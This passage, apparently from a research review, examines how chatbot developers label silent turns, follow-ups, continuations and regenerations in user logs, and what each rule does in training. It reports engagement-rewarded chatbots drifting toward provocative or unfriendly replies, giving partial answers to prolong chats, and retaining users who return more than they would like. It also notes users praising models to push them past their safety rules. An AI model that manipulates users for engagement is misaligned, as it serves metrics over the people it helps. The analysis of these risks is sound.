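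Users' follow-up messages often express no judgement. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat's longer conversations. Of the messages after the opening one, 55% were new requests, 36% were further attempts at the same request with some feedback, 7% repeated the request without adding anything, and 2% expressed praise or satisfaction. A pipeline that learns only from praise and complaints would therefore ignore more than half of these messages.

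These shares depend on how each paper defines its categories. Jin and colleagues count a substantially reworded request as a new request, while Liu and colleagues count rephrasing as negative feedback.

### Six labels and an unreliable classifier

Liu and colleagues label each message after the first as praise, "no feedback", or one of the four kinds of complaint described earlier. They hand-labelled 109 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS, the latter collected on a website people use mainly to compare models. Two annotators agreed fairly well on whether a message contained feedback, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa fell to 0.60 for agreement on which of the six labels applied.

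Feedback was common in these conversations, especially in later messages. Among second messages, 30 of 34 in WildChat and 43 of 74 in LMSYS contained feedback. From the fifth message onwards, 85 of 86 in WildChat and 24 of 25 in LMSYS did. These rates are too high to apply to ordinary logs, because the LMSYS conversations came from an earlier study that selected examples of feedback.

The paper's figures for how common silence is are also inconsistent. The counts by turn imply that 17% of the hand-labelled messages contained no feedback. The classifier's scores imply 33% in a test with two labels, feedback and no feedback, and about 75% in a test with three labels.

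The classifier was GPT-4o-mini, prompted with a few worked examples. On short excerpts, it found 69% of the messages that contained feedback and flagged none that didn't. It did much worse on whole conversations. In the two-label test, its results for every 100 messages were roughly as follows.

| | Classifier finds feedback | Classifier finds none |
|---|---|---|
| Message contains feedback | 24 | 43 |
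| Message contains no feedback | 15 | 18 |

In the two-label test, 43 of the 61 messages that the classifier labelled "no feedback" did contain feedback, an error rate of about 70%. In the three-label test, only 20% of the "no feedback" labels were wrong, but 70% of the messages labelled as complaints were not complaints. The classifier was also more accurate with three labels (55%) than with two (42%). Merging two labels cannot lower accuracy on the same predictions, so the tests must have differed in some other way. In either case, a developer who uses this classifier is training on many labels that a human reader would reject.

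### What the labels were worth in training

Liu and colleagues tried several ways of training on the logs. The simplest used KTO, which takes single answers marked good or bad and makes the good ones more likely. They labeled praised answers good and answers that drew complaints bad, and left out turns with no feedback. Praise was a doubtful label because many of the users who praised an answer in LMSYS were trying to get a model to break its safety rules, and used the praise to encourage it.

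The other methods replaced the logged answers with new ones from GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than those in the logs. In one, GPT-4o-mini was given the user's complaint and wrote an answer that addressed it. In another, it answered the same request without the complaint. For comparison, the researchers also sampled turns at random, regardless of what the user said next, and had GPT-4o-mini answer those requests from scratch. Silent turns therefore entered the training data only through the random sample, which kept only their requests.

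They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 conversations for each of these rewriting methods. GPT-4 scored the trained models' answers on MTBench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 longer, more detailed requests from WildBench. The table shows the scores after training on WildChat.

| Training data | MTBench, Vicuna | MTBench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
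|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Praise and complaints as labels (KTO) | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| Random turns, answered from scratch | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Turns with complaints, answered from scratch | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Turns with complaints, answered using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the content of the complaint gave the best MTBench scores but did worse than random turns on WildBench. When the data came from LMSYS, this method again did worse than random turns on WildBench for both models, and on MTBench it helped Vicuna but not Mistral. On WildBench, the best training data came from a pipeline that ignored users' reactions. Most of the improvement there probably came from imitating GPT-4o-mini.

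Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already specify what the user wants, so a model trained to guess at unstated wishes follows those requests less closely. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, training on the revised answer teaches the model to give vegan recipes to people who never asked for them. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* gives this example and filters out such cases. Gemini 3 Flash classified only 48% of the extracted complaints as ones that should change the answer for everyone who asks the same question. The rest mostly reflected one user's preferences, so a pipeline that treats every complaint as a failure will penalise acceptable answers.

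The same paper replies to Liu and colleagues, arguing that complaints are useful but that the evaluation hides this. In its experiments, models revised 1,000 answers that real users had complained about, with and without seeing the complaint. Gemini 3 Flash resolved the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it. For the much smaller Qwen3-8B, the figures were 53% and 26%. The researchers then took the cases where only the revision made with the complaint had resolved the problem, and asked a stronger model which revision was better. It chose the one made with the complaint 34% of the time for Gemini's revisions and 54% for Qwen's.

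This could explain part of the poor WildBench result, which a language model also scored. But the evidence from real users is weak. A judge model checked each revision against the complaint to decide whether it had resolved the problem, which favours revisions written using the complaint. When a person checked a sample of these verdicts, the kappa was only 0.24, compared with 0.81 for errors the researchers had planted. Liu and colleagues had also tried showing the complaint to the reward model that compared their answers. This raised the share of comparisons in which it preferred answers written using the complaint from 19% to 48% on LMSYS and from 9% to 44% on WildChat. The choice of evaluation therefore matters, but even with the complaint shown, the reward model preferred those answers less than half the time.

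The dispute concerns only turns with complaints. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* excludes praise and silence from its experiments, so it leaves open whether a developer could learn anything from either.

### Counting a new question as success

A developer can label a silent turn a success when the user changes the subject. Chugh, Mone and colleagues (2025) propose such a rule in *Improving Large Language Model Responses Using Implicit Feedback from Conversational Refinement Metrics*. A language model classifies each new user message as either a "refinement", which tries to repair the last answer and counts against it, or a "follow-up", which shows that the user's goal was met and counts in the answer's favour. Reinforcement learning then makes answers that lead to refinements less likely.

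The four inventors published the proposal in October 2025 on Technical Disclosure Commons, a website where people describe inventions publicly, often to prevent others from patenting them. The proposal's abstract names no company or product and reports no experiment. Its publication is not evidence that any chatbot has used the idea.

Under this rule, 4.5 litres would count as a successful answer because the user followed it with the colour question. In the figures from Jin and colleagues, new requests outnumber messages of praise by about 32 to 1, so if all of them counted as follow-ups, 97% of the positive labels would come from users who had expressed no approval. The rule would also penalise some good answers, because people refine drafts they like.

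No published test isolates the follow-up rule, but Kleine Buening and colleagues ran a cruder experiment. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to imitate every answer in their WildChat selection, whatever the user said next. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers with a reference model's, fell from 37.9% to 18.9%. Its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 81.9% to 73.2%. The experiment shows that copying logged answers indiscriminately can make a model worse, but it is an unfairly hard test of the follow-up rule. Earlier analysis had found dissatisfaction in more than half of the selected conversations, and many answers came from GPT-3.5, which is weaker than Qwen3-4B on several such tests.

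### Keeping the request and ignoring the reaction

Jin and colleagues avoid deciding what silence means. Their approach, reinforcement learning from human interaction, uses a separate method for each kind of turn.

When a user tries again with feedback, the model rewrites its answer to address it. The rewrite and the original form a pair, and training makes the rewrite more likely relative to the original. When a request draws no feedback, the model writes 64 new answers, an existing reward model scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers form the pair. The scoring also uses a "persona", a short summary of what the user seems to like, such as statistics or informal language, drawn from their other conversations. A silent turn therefore contributes a realistic request to train on, but the silence doesn't count in favour of the original answer. For the paint question, the reward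 model would have to score the correct answer, 9 litres, above the others without any evidence from the user's behaviour.

To test this, Jin and colleagues set aside conversations from 100 WildChat users and had OpenAI's o3 compare the new models' answers with ChatGPT's original ones. The starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, won 32.5% of comparisons. Training on rewrites raised that to 52.0%. The method for requests without feedback reached 51.3%, or 47.9% with the same reward model but no personas. So about four-fifths of that method's gain required only requests and a good reward model, with no information about the user.

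Jin and colleagues also used the scoring model when training on complaints, to discard rewrites that scored below the original, and they added a further quality filter. In a separate analysis, they report that training on rewrites gained 23.4 points on their user-based evaluation with filtering and 2.5 without it. Raw complaints were apparently too noisy to train on directly, which fits the error rates that Liu and colleagues measured.

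The data is also flawed because the users were reacting to answers that are no longer in it. To avoid training on ChatGPT's writing, the researchers kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from Llama, written to fit the surrounding conversation. A user who objected that ChatGPT's answer lacked statistics may now appear to be objecting to a Llama answer that includes them.

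### Letting the message set the size of the update

Kleine Buening and colleagues do without a classifier. Their method, called SDPO, asks how the model would have answered if it had known what the user was going to write next. It gives the model the original conversation again with the user's next message added as a hint, and compares the probability of each word of the original answer with and without the hint. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The update for a word is

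A = ln(probability with the hint / probability without it)

Training makes the word more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and complains. If the complaint lowers the probability of an unnecessary word from 0.20 to 0.02, then A = ln(0.1) = −2.3, which strongly discourages the word. If the user instead changes the subject and the probability barely moves, from 0.20 to 0.21, then A is about 0.05.

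The method therefore gives silence a low weight without anyone setting one. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks for an email to a teammate and then for 27 times 4, and the updates to the email are close to zero throughout. They sometimes found weakly positive updates after a change of subject, especially on words the model had been unsure of. This calls for some caution, since a model may well be unsure of a word because the word is wrong. The question about colours gives no hint that 4.5 litres is too little, so the method would at best leave the mistake uncorrected and might slightly reinforce it. The researchers illustrate these effects with selected examples and don't measure how such small updates add up over millions of silent turns.

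They tested the effect of including more uninformative messages. Their main training set came from a selection that keeps about 3% of WildChat and favours conversations with corrections and complaints. They repeated the training on the same number of randomly chosen conversations. Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval win rate rose from 49.3% to 51.9% with the selected conversations and to 50.7% with the random ones. On a set of hard mathematics and coding requests, its score rose from 14.0 to 15.5 with the selected conversations but fell to 13.4 with the random ones. Ordinary conversations still helped a little on some tests, presumably because they include some corrections too, but including more turns that contain little information about the answer's quality weakened the result.

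In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) split each message into parts and compare each part with the set of all answers that would fully satisfy the original request. A part is a Fix if every such answer must have the property the user mentions, and a Spec, or optional refinement, if only some of them have it. Anything that gives no reliable direction, including an unrelated new request, is Null. In their example, correcting a fact is a Fix, asking for an analogy with a kitchen is a Spec, and asking for a poem about something else is Null.

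A main adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to the model, learns the Fixes as default behaviour. A second adapter learns from the Specs when to revise an answer further. Null parts produce no positive update. Even in logs that earlier researchers had selected for feedback, about 38% of the parts were Null. Another model judged that only 50% of the tasks in those logs had feedback that was relevant, specific and clear enough to act on, compared with 97% when a simulated user wrote the feedback. Experiments with simulated users may therefore make learning from conversations look easier than it is.

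The method of Li and colleagues improved Ministral3, a 14-billion-parameter model, by 3.8 points on IFEval and 2.5 on AlpacaEval. Treating each message as a single piece of feedback reduced those gains by 1.8 and 1.1 points. In a separate test with simulated feedback, SDPO, which uses the whole message as its hint, lowered the same model's score from 49.8 to 48.7, while Li and colleagues' method raised it to 53.2.

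Silent turns may still influence training, because the second adapter learns from examples labelled "keep" as well as "apply", and a turn with no Spec can supply a "keep" example. When the researchers removed the "keep" examples, the IFEval score fell from 69.7 to 57.6 because the model interfered with answers that already met the instructions. A label that means "no further change needed" seems to suit silence better than one that means "good answer", because it is a weaker claim.

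| Pipeline | The user changes the subject | The user sends nothing more |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, praise and complaints as labels | dropped | dropped |
| Chugh and colleagues | counted as a success | no message to classify |
| Jin and colleagues | request reused, original answer not judged | request reused, original answer not judged |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues | update near zero, sometimes slightly positive | dropped |
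| Li and colleagues | no positive update, but possibly a "keep" example | left out |

Developers can also reward continuation or the absence of a retry directly, without reading the message at all.

### Watching how silent users read

When users type nothing about an answer, their behaviour on the page may still show what they thought of it. Chang and colleagues recorded the mouse movements and gaze of 59 paid workers, ten times a second, across 1,336 questions. In 695 cases, the worker saw two answers side by side. The researchers used each recording to measure things such as how far the worker had read and how long they had spent on each answer. Workers tended to prefer the answer they had read further into.

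Mouse data contributed more than gaze data to the rise in the reward model's accuracy from 55% to 64%. Accuracy was 63% without gaze data and 61% without mouse data. Mouse data was most useful for long answers, because people have to scroll through them but can read a short answer with the pointer somewhere else. It is also easier to collect, because developers can record mouse movements on any website but would need permission to use a webcam.

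The researchers then used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models, and GPT-4.1-mini scored the results out of 10. Predictions based on mouse and text data improved the average score by 0.35, compared with 0.12 for a reward model that read only the text and 0.11 for training on the workers' own ratings. The predictions may have worked better than the ratings themselves because they came with a level of confidence, which let the training concentrate on the clearest cases. Adding gaze data to the mouse data reduced the gain to 0.19, perhaps because the webcam recordings were noisy.

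These workers weren't silent in the usual sense, because they had to spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation and rate every answer before asking another question, and the reward model learned from those ratings. Someone using a chatbot at work may skim, switch windows or leave the pointer on a paragraph while away from the desk. The researchers also chose topics that the workers knew little about, and models that seldom make obvious mistakes, so the recordings show which answer people liked but not which was correct. The user with the paint might have read "4.5 litres" closely whether or not it was right.

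### When the next message misleads

The most common mistake in labelling silent turns is probably to take politeness for satisfaction. Suppose a user asks why a spreadsheet formula returns an error, and the chatbot replies with general advice about checking formulas. The user writes, "OK, thanks. Can you draft a reminder to a client?" They have given up on the formula, but the message looks like one from a user who has fixed it. A follow-up rule records a success, and a classifier that looks for praise may do the same because of the "thanks". In the three-label test by Liu and colleagues, only 26% of the messages the classifier labelled as praise were praise. Dropping the turn avoids a false positive label, but it removes a failure the developer would want to know about.

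Pipelines can also attach a reaction to the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues assume that feedback refers to the most recent answer, but acknowledge that users sometimes return to an earlier one. If the user discovers the paint shortage three messages later and complains, the pipeline may penalise a good answer about sanding and leave the label on the earlier 4.5-litre answer unchanged.

Users who contradict themselves without realising it are a harder case. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human–LLM Dialogue* (Wang, Zhu and Ning, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a trip for his wife and kids that avoids crowded places, then later asks for a wine-pairing dinner and a late-night jazz show. He hasn't said that the children are staying at home, so a good assistant would ask whether they are coming. Wang, Zhu and Ning call this an implicit conflict,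 as distinct from an explicit revision, where the user openly changes an earlier requirement, and from normal dialogue, where the new message fits the old ones.

Wang and colleagues tested 16 language models on a small set of Chinese and English conversations. When the models only had to reply, they detected an average of 20% of the implicit conflicts, and the best detected 32%. When asked to sort the messages into the three categories, they detected 25% on average, and the best detected 53%. They often classified missed conflicts as normal dialogue.

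The error can distort labels. If the chatbot books the jazz show without asking and the user moves on to hotels, a follow-up rule rewards it even though it missed the conflict. If the user later complains that the evening is unsuitable for children, the chatbot is penalised for doing what he asked. And if the classifier mistakes the jazz request for a correction, the original family itinerary gets a bad label although nothing was wrong with it.

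Because these conflicts rarely come with a clear signal, Wang and colleagues generated 2,487 training examples, including artificial conflicts built from WildChat conversations. A small model trained on them, Qwen3.5-4B, detected conflicts better than much larger general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.8. Wang and colleagues designed the detector to run before the chatbot replies, so that the chatbot can ask the user what they want. A developer could also run the detector over old logs and withhold the positive label wherever the chatbot carried out a conflicting request without asking.

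## Rewarding continued conversation and unregenerated answers

In 2023 two research groups published experiments in which they rewarded a chatbot for keeping users talking. Irvine and colleagues tested the idea on live users of the Chai app. Pang and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, tested it on saved conversations and had people compare the resulting replies. Both groups worked on social chatbots, which people use for company or amusement, so a long conversation was a plausible sign of success.

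### Conversation length in place of ratings

Before either experiment, Shalyminov, Dušek and Lemon (2018), in *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation*, used conversation length instead of ratings to train part of Alana, a chatbot that competed in Amazon's 2017 Alexa Prize. Owners of Amazon's Echo speakers talked to Alana and were then asked to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they would like to talk to it again. Fewer than half of the conversations received a rating.

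Alana was a collection of smaller bots that each proposed a reply, and a ranking model chose between them. The researchers trained one ranker to distinguish replies in long conversations from those in short ones, and another to distinguish replies in highly rated conversations from those in poorly rated ones. Every reply inherited the label of its whole conversation, so a dull remark in the middle of a long chat counted as good.

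To compare the rankers, Shalyminov and colleagues collected replies that users had praised with phrases such as "that's pretty cool". Each ranker had to choose between a praised reply and one taken at random from elsewhere in the data. With 500,000 training examples each, the ranker trained on ratings was right 84.7% of the time and the one trained on conversation length 82.4%. Adding unrated conversations to the training data raised the length ranker to 87%. The test was easy, though, because a random reply is usually off topic. A ranker can score well without being able to choose between two sensible replies.

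The ratings were barely correlated with conversation length (0.11, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). Length was more closely correlated with the number of turns in which users praised the bot (0.67), which encouraged the researchers to use length. But it was also correlated with the number of turns containing negative feedback (0.49). A long conversation gives people more chances both to praise and to complain, so both correlations could arise even if length had nothing to do with quality. The researchers removed the longest conversations from the training data because in some of them the users were repeating themselves.

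People were asked to rate whether they wanted to come back, and conversation length correlated only weakly with their ratings. A chatbot could therefore hold longer conversations without making people more willing to return, and the Chai experiment measured both outcomes.

### Live tests on the Chai app

Irvine and colleagues trained their reward models on Chai's 50 million partial conversations, using three labelling rules. Under the continuation rule, an answer is good if at least K more user messages follow it. The paper's printed formula for this rule labels one answer both good and bad, but according to the text, only the last answer in a conversation is bad when K is 1. Under the retry rule, an answer is good unless the user regenerates it. Under the combined rule, an answer is good if the user sends at least two more messages and doesn't regenerate it.

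The chatbot was GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that the company had trained further on novels because ordinary dialogue data had made it bland. Irvine and colleagues used best-of-N selection, in which a reward model picks one reply from several candidates, usually four, so the chatbot's weights stayed the same throughout the tests. They randomly assigned users either to this system or to the same chatbot without a reward model. Most tests compared conversation length over about 12 hours. To measure retention, they followed groups of at least 10,000 new users for 30 days.

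The most informative test ran a reward model for each rule at the same time. The table shows the changes relative to the chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Mean conversation length | Share of answers regenerated | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not regenerate | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

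The continuation model lengthened conversations the most but raised retention the least. Its retention gain was half that of the retry model and two-fifths that of the combined model. A team that looked only at conversation length would have chosen the continuation model and dismissed the retry model as nearly useless.

The margins of error on the retention figures are about 4.5 percentage points each. If these are standard errors, the gap between the continuation and retry models is about two standard errors, which is reasonable evidence of a real difference. The gap between the retry and combined models is less than one standard error, so it is unclear whether rewarding continuation adds anything when a developer already rewards the absence of a retry. The changes are also relative, so if 10 in every 100 new users were still active on day 30 without a reward model, a rise of 30.3% would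 mean about 13 were.

This may be because a retry is a reaction to a particular answer, whereas continuation also depends on how much free time the user has and whether the last reply ended with a question. A reward model trained on continuation may therefore favour replies that prompt a response now but give the user no reason to return next week. Irvine and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the third column of the table complicates it. The model trained to avoid retries retained more users but didn't reduce retries any more than the continuation model did, so fewer retries alone can't explain its extra retention.

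The star ratings also suggest that learning from the answers people reject helps. Chai's users gave the top rating, four stars, 84.3% of the time. A reward model that predicted whether a reply would get at least two stars lengthened conversations by 8.7%, and one that predicted at least three lengthened them by 9.8%. Predicting four stars added only 1.2%, which was within the margin of error. Avoiding replies that people disliked apparently lengthened this chatbot's conversations more than looking for their favourites did.

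### What conversation length measures

Irvine and colleagues also deliberately slowed the chatbot down. One second of added delay shortened conversations by 3%, and two seconds by 6.1%. Conversation length therefore reflects the speed of the system as well as the quality of the answer. Drawing 16 candidates instead of four lengthened conversations by a further 13.6%, but every extra candidate takes computing time and can delay the reply, so the researchers stayed with four.

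*Unveiling the Impact of Multi-Modal Interactions on User Engagement* (2024) reports that users had longer conversations and returned more often when the chatbot wrote longer messages. Engagement was also higher when consecutive chatbot messages repeated each other slightly. These are correlations, but a reward model trained on continuation could learn to favor longer or slightly repetitive messages even when they aren't better answers.

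The average leaves out the heaviest use. Half of Chai's conversations had ten or fewer messages, but 1.2% had more than 500 and 0.1% had more than 5,000. A few very long conversations could greatly change the average, so Irvine and colleagues included only conversations of up to 100 messages. If a change to the chatbot lengthened a conversation from 90 messages to 150, that conversation would therefore drop out of the calculation and the average could fall.

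Chai also limited non-paying users to 70 messages a day, and the company's records show a spike in conversations of that length. If a user stopped because of the limit and did not resume the conversation, the continuation rule would label the last answer as bad.

The paper is unfinished, and its posted version has "X%" in place of several results, including the improvement from raising K from 1 to 2. The broad pattern comes from random assignment and large groups, so it deserves more weight than the exact figures. Irvine and colleagues didn't measure whether the answers were accurate or whether users were better off. Accuracy may matter little when a chatbot is playing a fictional character, but higher retention could include users who return more often than they would like.

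### What the chosen replies were like

Chai's tests measured how users behaved but didn't examine how the replies had changed. Pang and colleagues examined the replies that each target favoured, without testing whether those replies kept real users talking.

The researchers' training data contained 3.1 million BlenderBot replies from August 2022 to January 2023. They trained separate classifiers to predict different user reactions from the conversation and the chatbot's reply. The target reactions included any reply at all, a reply of at least 20 words, and a reply of at least five words that a separate emotion classifier judged joyful. A 3-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot then wrote 20 candidate replies, and the classifier for the chosen target picked one.

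Crowdworkers compared each chosen reply with the chatbot's ordinary one. Five workers judged each pair by majority vote, with instructions to prefer sensible, engaging and friendly replies. The researchers used an OpenAI model, gpt-3.5-turbo, instead of crowdworkers to judge whether a reply was controversial or unfriendly, and it agreed with the researchers' own judgements of such traits more than 90% of the time. They had also tried using it to choose the better reply, but it matched their choices in only 64.5% of cases, compared with 86% for the crowdworkers.

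In the table, the preference lead is the percentage of comparisons won by the new reply minus the percentage won by the ordinary one.

| Target | Preference lead (points) | Controversial | Unfriendly | Off topic | Seeks information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary BlenderBot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 11.5% | 32.5% |
| The user replies | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 16.0% | 47.5% |
| The user replies at length | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 46.0% |
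| The user replies joyfully | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 12.0% | 49.0% |

Rewarding any reply from the user produced no gain in preference. The new replies won 32 of 100 comparisons, lost 33 and tied 35. With so few comparisons, the true difference could be as large as about 16 points in either direction. The other two targets had 200 comparisons each and significant leads. However, the researchers collected the second 100 comparisons only for targets that looked promising after the first 100, so those leads are probably somewhat too large.

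The chosen replies were also more provocative. When Pang and colleagues rewarded any reply from the user, controversial messages rose from 34 to 49 out of 200, and unfriendly ones from 18 to 25. The first increase is of borderline statistical significance, and the second could be due to chance. Pang and colleagues suggest that the classifier may favour remarks that provoke the user to reply again.

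The original BlenderBot 3 conversations give some support to this suggestion. Xu and colleagues separated the adversarial conversations, in which a safety filter had flagged more than 5% of the messages, from the rest. The adversarial conversations were longer, averaging 25.2 messages compared with 22.1, but crowdworkers judged fewer of the chatbot's messages in them to be good (77.2% compared with 85.5%). A rule that rewards length would therefore slightly favour the conversations that went worse.

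Rewarding any reply did so little partly because nearly every message got one. BlenderBot 3 sent about 12 messages per conversation, and only the last can go unanswered, so the rule labels roughly 11 in 12 messages as good. The classifier accordingly gave ordinary replies an average score of 0.957 out of 1 and the chosen ones 0.999, which left little room to separate a fine reply from an excellent one. The 20-word target left much more room, with the average rising from 0.332 for ordinary replies to 0.708 for the chosen ones.

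The 20-word target may have worked better because a long message takes effort to write. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that a long message can still be a tirade. Unfriendly replies were as common under this target as when a reply of any length counted, but controversial replies stayed at their original level. The paper's general conclusion that length-based targets increase both kinds of reply therefore holds only in part.

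The joy target depends on both whether the user replied and what they wrote. It halved the share of controversial replies and improved preference, which makes it the most attractive of the three for small talk. However, Pang and colleagues warn that reducing controversy could discourage conversations about injustice or a bad day. A recently bereaved user is unlikely to answer joyfully however well the chatbot responds, so the joy target would count a kind reply as a failure.

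Pang and colleagues also tried to predict whether a conversation would continue for a given number of turns, from two to ten. Their best classifier was right 58.7% of the time on a test where guessing would score 50%, so they abandoned the target. Irvine and colleagues similarly found that K = 2 worked better than K = 1 in their own rule, but higher values didn't help. A single reply has little influence on how long a conversation lasts, so a label based on events several messages later contains little information about that reply.

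### Later use in products

Meta has since used continuation in a product, but in a limited role. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained separate models to predict several user reactions, including whether the user writes again within ten minutes, but they trained their main reward model on annotators' comparisons of how engaging replies were.

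The developers used the continuation model only to help choose training examples. A model wrote several replies to a real user's message, and the system kept the highest-scoring reply if its score passed a threshold. The developers then trained the next chatbot to imitate these replies. They used the predicted chances of continuation and of a thumbs-up as additional scores for ranking replies, but not as direct rewards in reinforcement learning.

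One of their reasons was that models of user reactions gave too much weight to the mood of earlier messages and too little to the latest reply. Another was that the proportions of positive and negative labels differed greatly between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model could predict the label from the kind of conversation without assessing the reply. The developers also cite the failure of their twelfth version. A reward model trained on user traffic rated that version's replies higher 70.7% of the time, but in live tests engagement per active user fell by 2.9%.

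Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement in week-long live tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much each active user engaged. Each version combined several changes, and some added new features such as image generation, so these figures do not isolate the effect of rewarding continuation. Nie and colleagues do not list regeneration among the signals they tested, although Chai's results suggest it was the better target for retention.

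The developers of Ash, a mental-health chatbot, try to get users to return later rather than to send another message. *SAGE* (2026) describes eight rounds in which a program rewrote Ash's instructions and tested the new versions on users for about 48 hours each. The developers kept the version that improved next-day retention most in each round. Multiplying the measured gains gives a 29.4% improvement, but according to the paper this figure is inflated because the highest-scoring version in each round was probably helped by luck. Next-day retention across the whole product rose by 13.7% over the same period.

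A second paper about Ash, *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026), uses a model to predict from a finished conversation whether the user will come back, and makes that prediction one part of the reward. According to the paper, retention is not the objective itself, but people have to return to benefit. It cites evidence that people who use Ash more also improve more on the PHQ-9, a questionnaire about symptoms of depression. This is a better defence than retention alone, but the direction of cause is uncertain, since people who are already recovering may find it easier to keep coming back.

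None of these later projects repeats Chai's comparison between rewarding continuation and rewarding the absence of a retry. The finding that the two rewards affect length and retention so differently still comes from one test of one app.

### When a good answer ends the conversation

The case for rewarding continuation is much weaker for a chatbot that people use to get something done. Someone who asks how to remove limescale from a kettle wants to get on with cleaning it, and a better answer lets them leave the conversation sooner.

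Suppose a social chatbot and a task assistant each give 800 good answers and 200 bad ones. Users of the social chatbot leave after 5% of good answers and 15% of bad ones. Users of the task assistant leave after 50% of good answers, because they have what they need, and after 30% of bad ones, because they have given up.

| | Social chatbot | Task assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers after which the user leaves | 40 | 400 |
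| Bad answers after which the user leaves | 30 | 60 |
| Chance that an answer was good if the user left | 57% | 87% |
| Chance that an answer was good if the user continued | 82% | 74% |

Continuation raises the chance that an answer was good from 80% to 82% for the social chatbot, but lowers it from 80% to 74% for the task assistant. The continuation rule would label 460 of the task assistant's answers as bad, even though 400 of them would be good. Reversing the rule would correct those 400 labels but would also reward the 60 bad answers that made people give up.

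Search engines have the same problem. A search with no click may mean that the results were useless, or that the user found the answer on the results page, as when somebody checks tomorrow's weather and reads the forecast at the top. Search researchers call the second case good abandonment. An engine trained to count every search without a click as a failure would learn to hide the forecast behind a link.

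The wording of a search hints at which kind of abandonment is likely, because a results page can fully answer a question about the weather but can't complete a flight booking. Chat requests vary similarly, since a currency conversion needs one reply while help with a novel may need dozens. But a chatbot can answer almost any request in full on the page, so a user who leaves could be satisfied in far more cases than one who abandons a search.

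Best-of-N selection would make answers worse because of this labelling error. Suppose one candidate explains every step of cleaning the kettle, and another gives only the first step and asks whether the user would like the next. The second is more likely to get a reply, so a reward model trained on continuation would score it higher. The developer might then see longer conversations and conclude that the assistant had become more helpful.

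A time limit adds another source of error. Under Meta's ten-minute rule, a recipe would count as a failure if the user spent an hour following it before coming back with a question about the sauce.

Evidence from Meta's general assistant also shows that the end of a conversation can be a good sign. Han and colleagues found that messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. They also found that people who gave hearts to a larger share of the chatbot's messages on their first day were more likely to return. A share 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of being active between days 8 and 14, after accounting for how many messages people sent on the first day. Many of those hearts probably came at the end of a conversation, on an answer that the continuation rule would label as bad.

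Rewarding hearts had the opposite effect from rewarding continuation. In live tests, the version that Han and colleagues trained most strongly on hearts used "bye" in 2.8% of its messages, up from 0.72%, and asked about half as many follow-up questions. A version trained less strongly on hearts answered one greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. Neither signal shows whether the user had finished, so rewarding continuation risks producing a chatbot that won't let people leave, and rewarding hearts risks producing one that sends them away early.

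The retry rule avoids this mistake because it still counts an answer as good if it solves the problem and ends the conversation. That makes it safer for a task assistant, although it also counts answers as good when they drove users away or when users had to reword the request to get a better one. The combined rule had the highest retention on Chai's app but would suit a task assistant badly. It requires two more messages from the user, so it would label the last two answers in every conversation as bad, including the one that solved the problem.

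## Bad answers that users do not complain about

Some users don't notice that an answer is bad, some notice and say nothing, and some leave. In a chat log, these users often look the same as satisfied ones. To find these failures, researchers have had strong language models reread old conversations, asked users which answers disappointed them, and planted errors to see who objects.

### A hundred thousand conversations reread

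*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) examines 100,000 English conversations sampled from WildChat, excluding immediate refusals and conversations tagged as adversarial or explicit. Users had these conversations with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model from 2026, judged whether each conversation contained a failure and whether the user reacted to it.

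A failure is visible if the user reacted to it, for example by correcting the chatbot, showing frustration or restating the request, and invisible otherwise. A conversation is mixed if the user reacted to some failures but not others. Opus found failures in 62,557 conversations, of which 79% were invisible, 12% visible and 9% mixed. Potts and Sudhof conclude that a monitoring system that relies on overt signs would catch just 12% of failures. But it should also flag the mixed conversations, which would bring the total to 21% of the conversations with failures.

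The 79% needs some care because 63% of the conversations contained only one user message. Users who leave after the first answer cannot object to it, so any failure in those conversations is invisible by definition. In longer conversations, the invisible share was 50%, which is the better estimate of how often users who were still in the conversation failed to react. Potts and Sudhof argue that single-message conversations do not account for most of the invisible failures, but their totals imply that about 73% came from them.

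The researchers sorted the invisible failures into eight types, and a conversation could belong to more than one.

| Type | What happens |
|---|---|
| Walkaway | The user stops with the request unresolved and gives no reason |
| Silent mismatch | The answer is plausible but serves a different goal from the user's |
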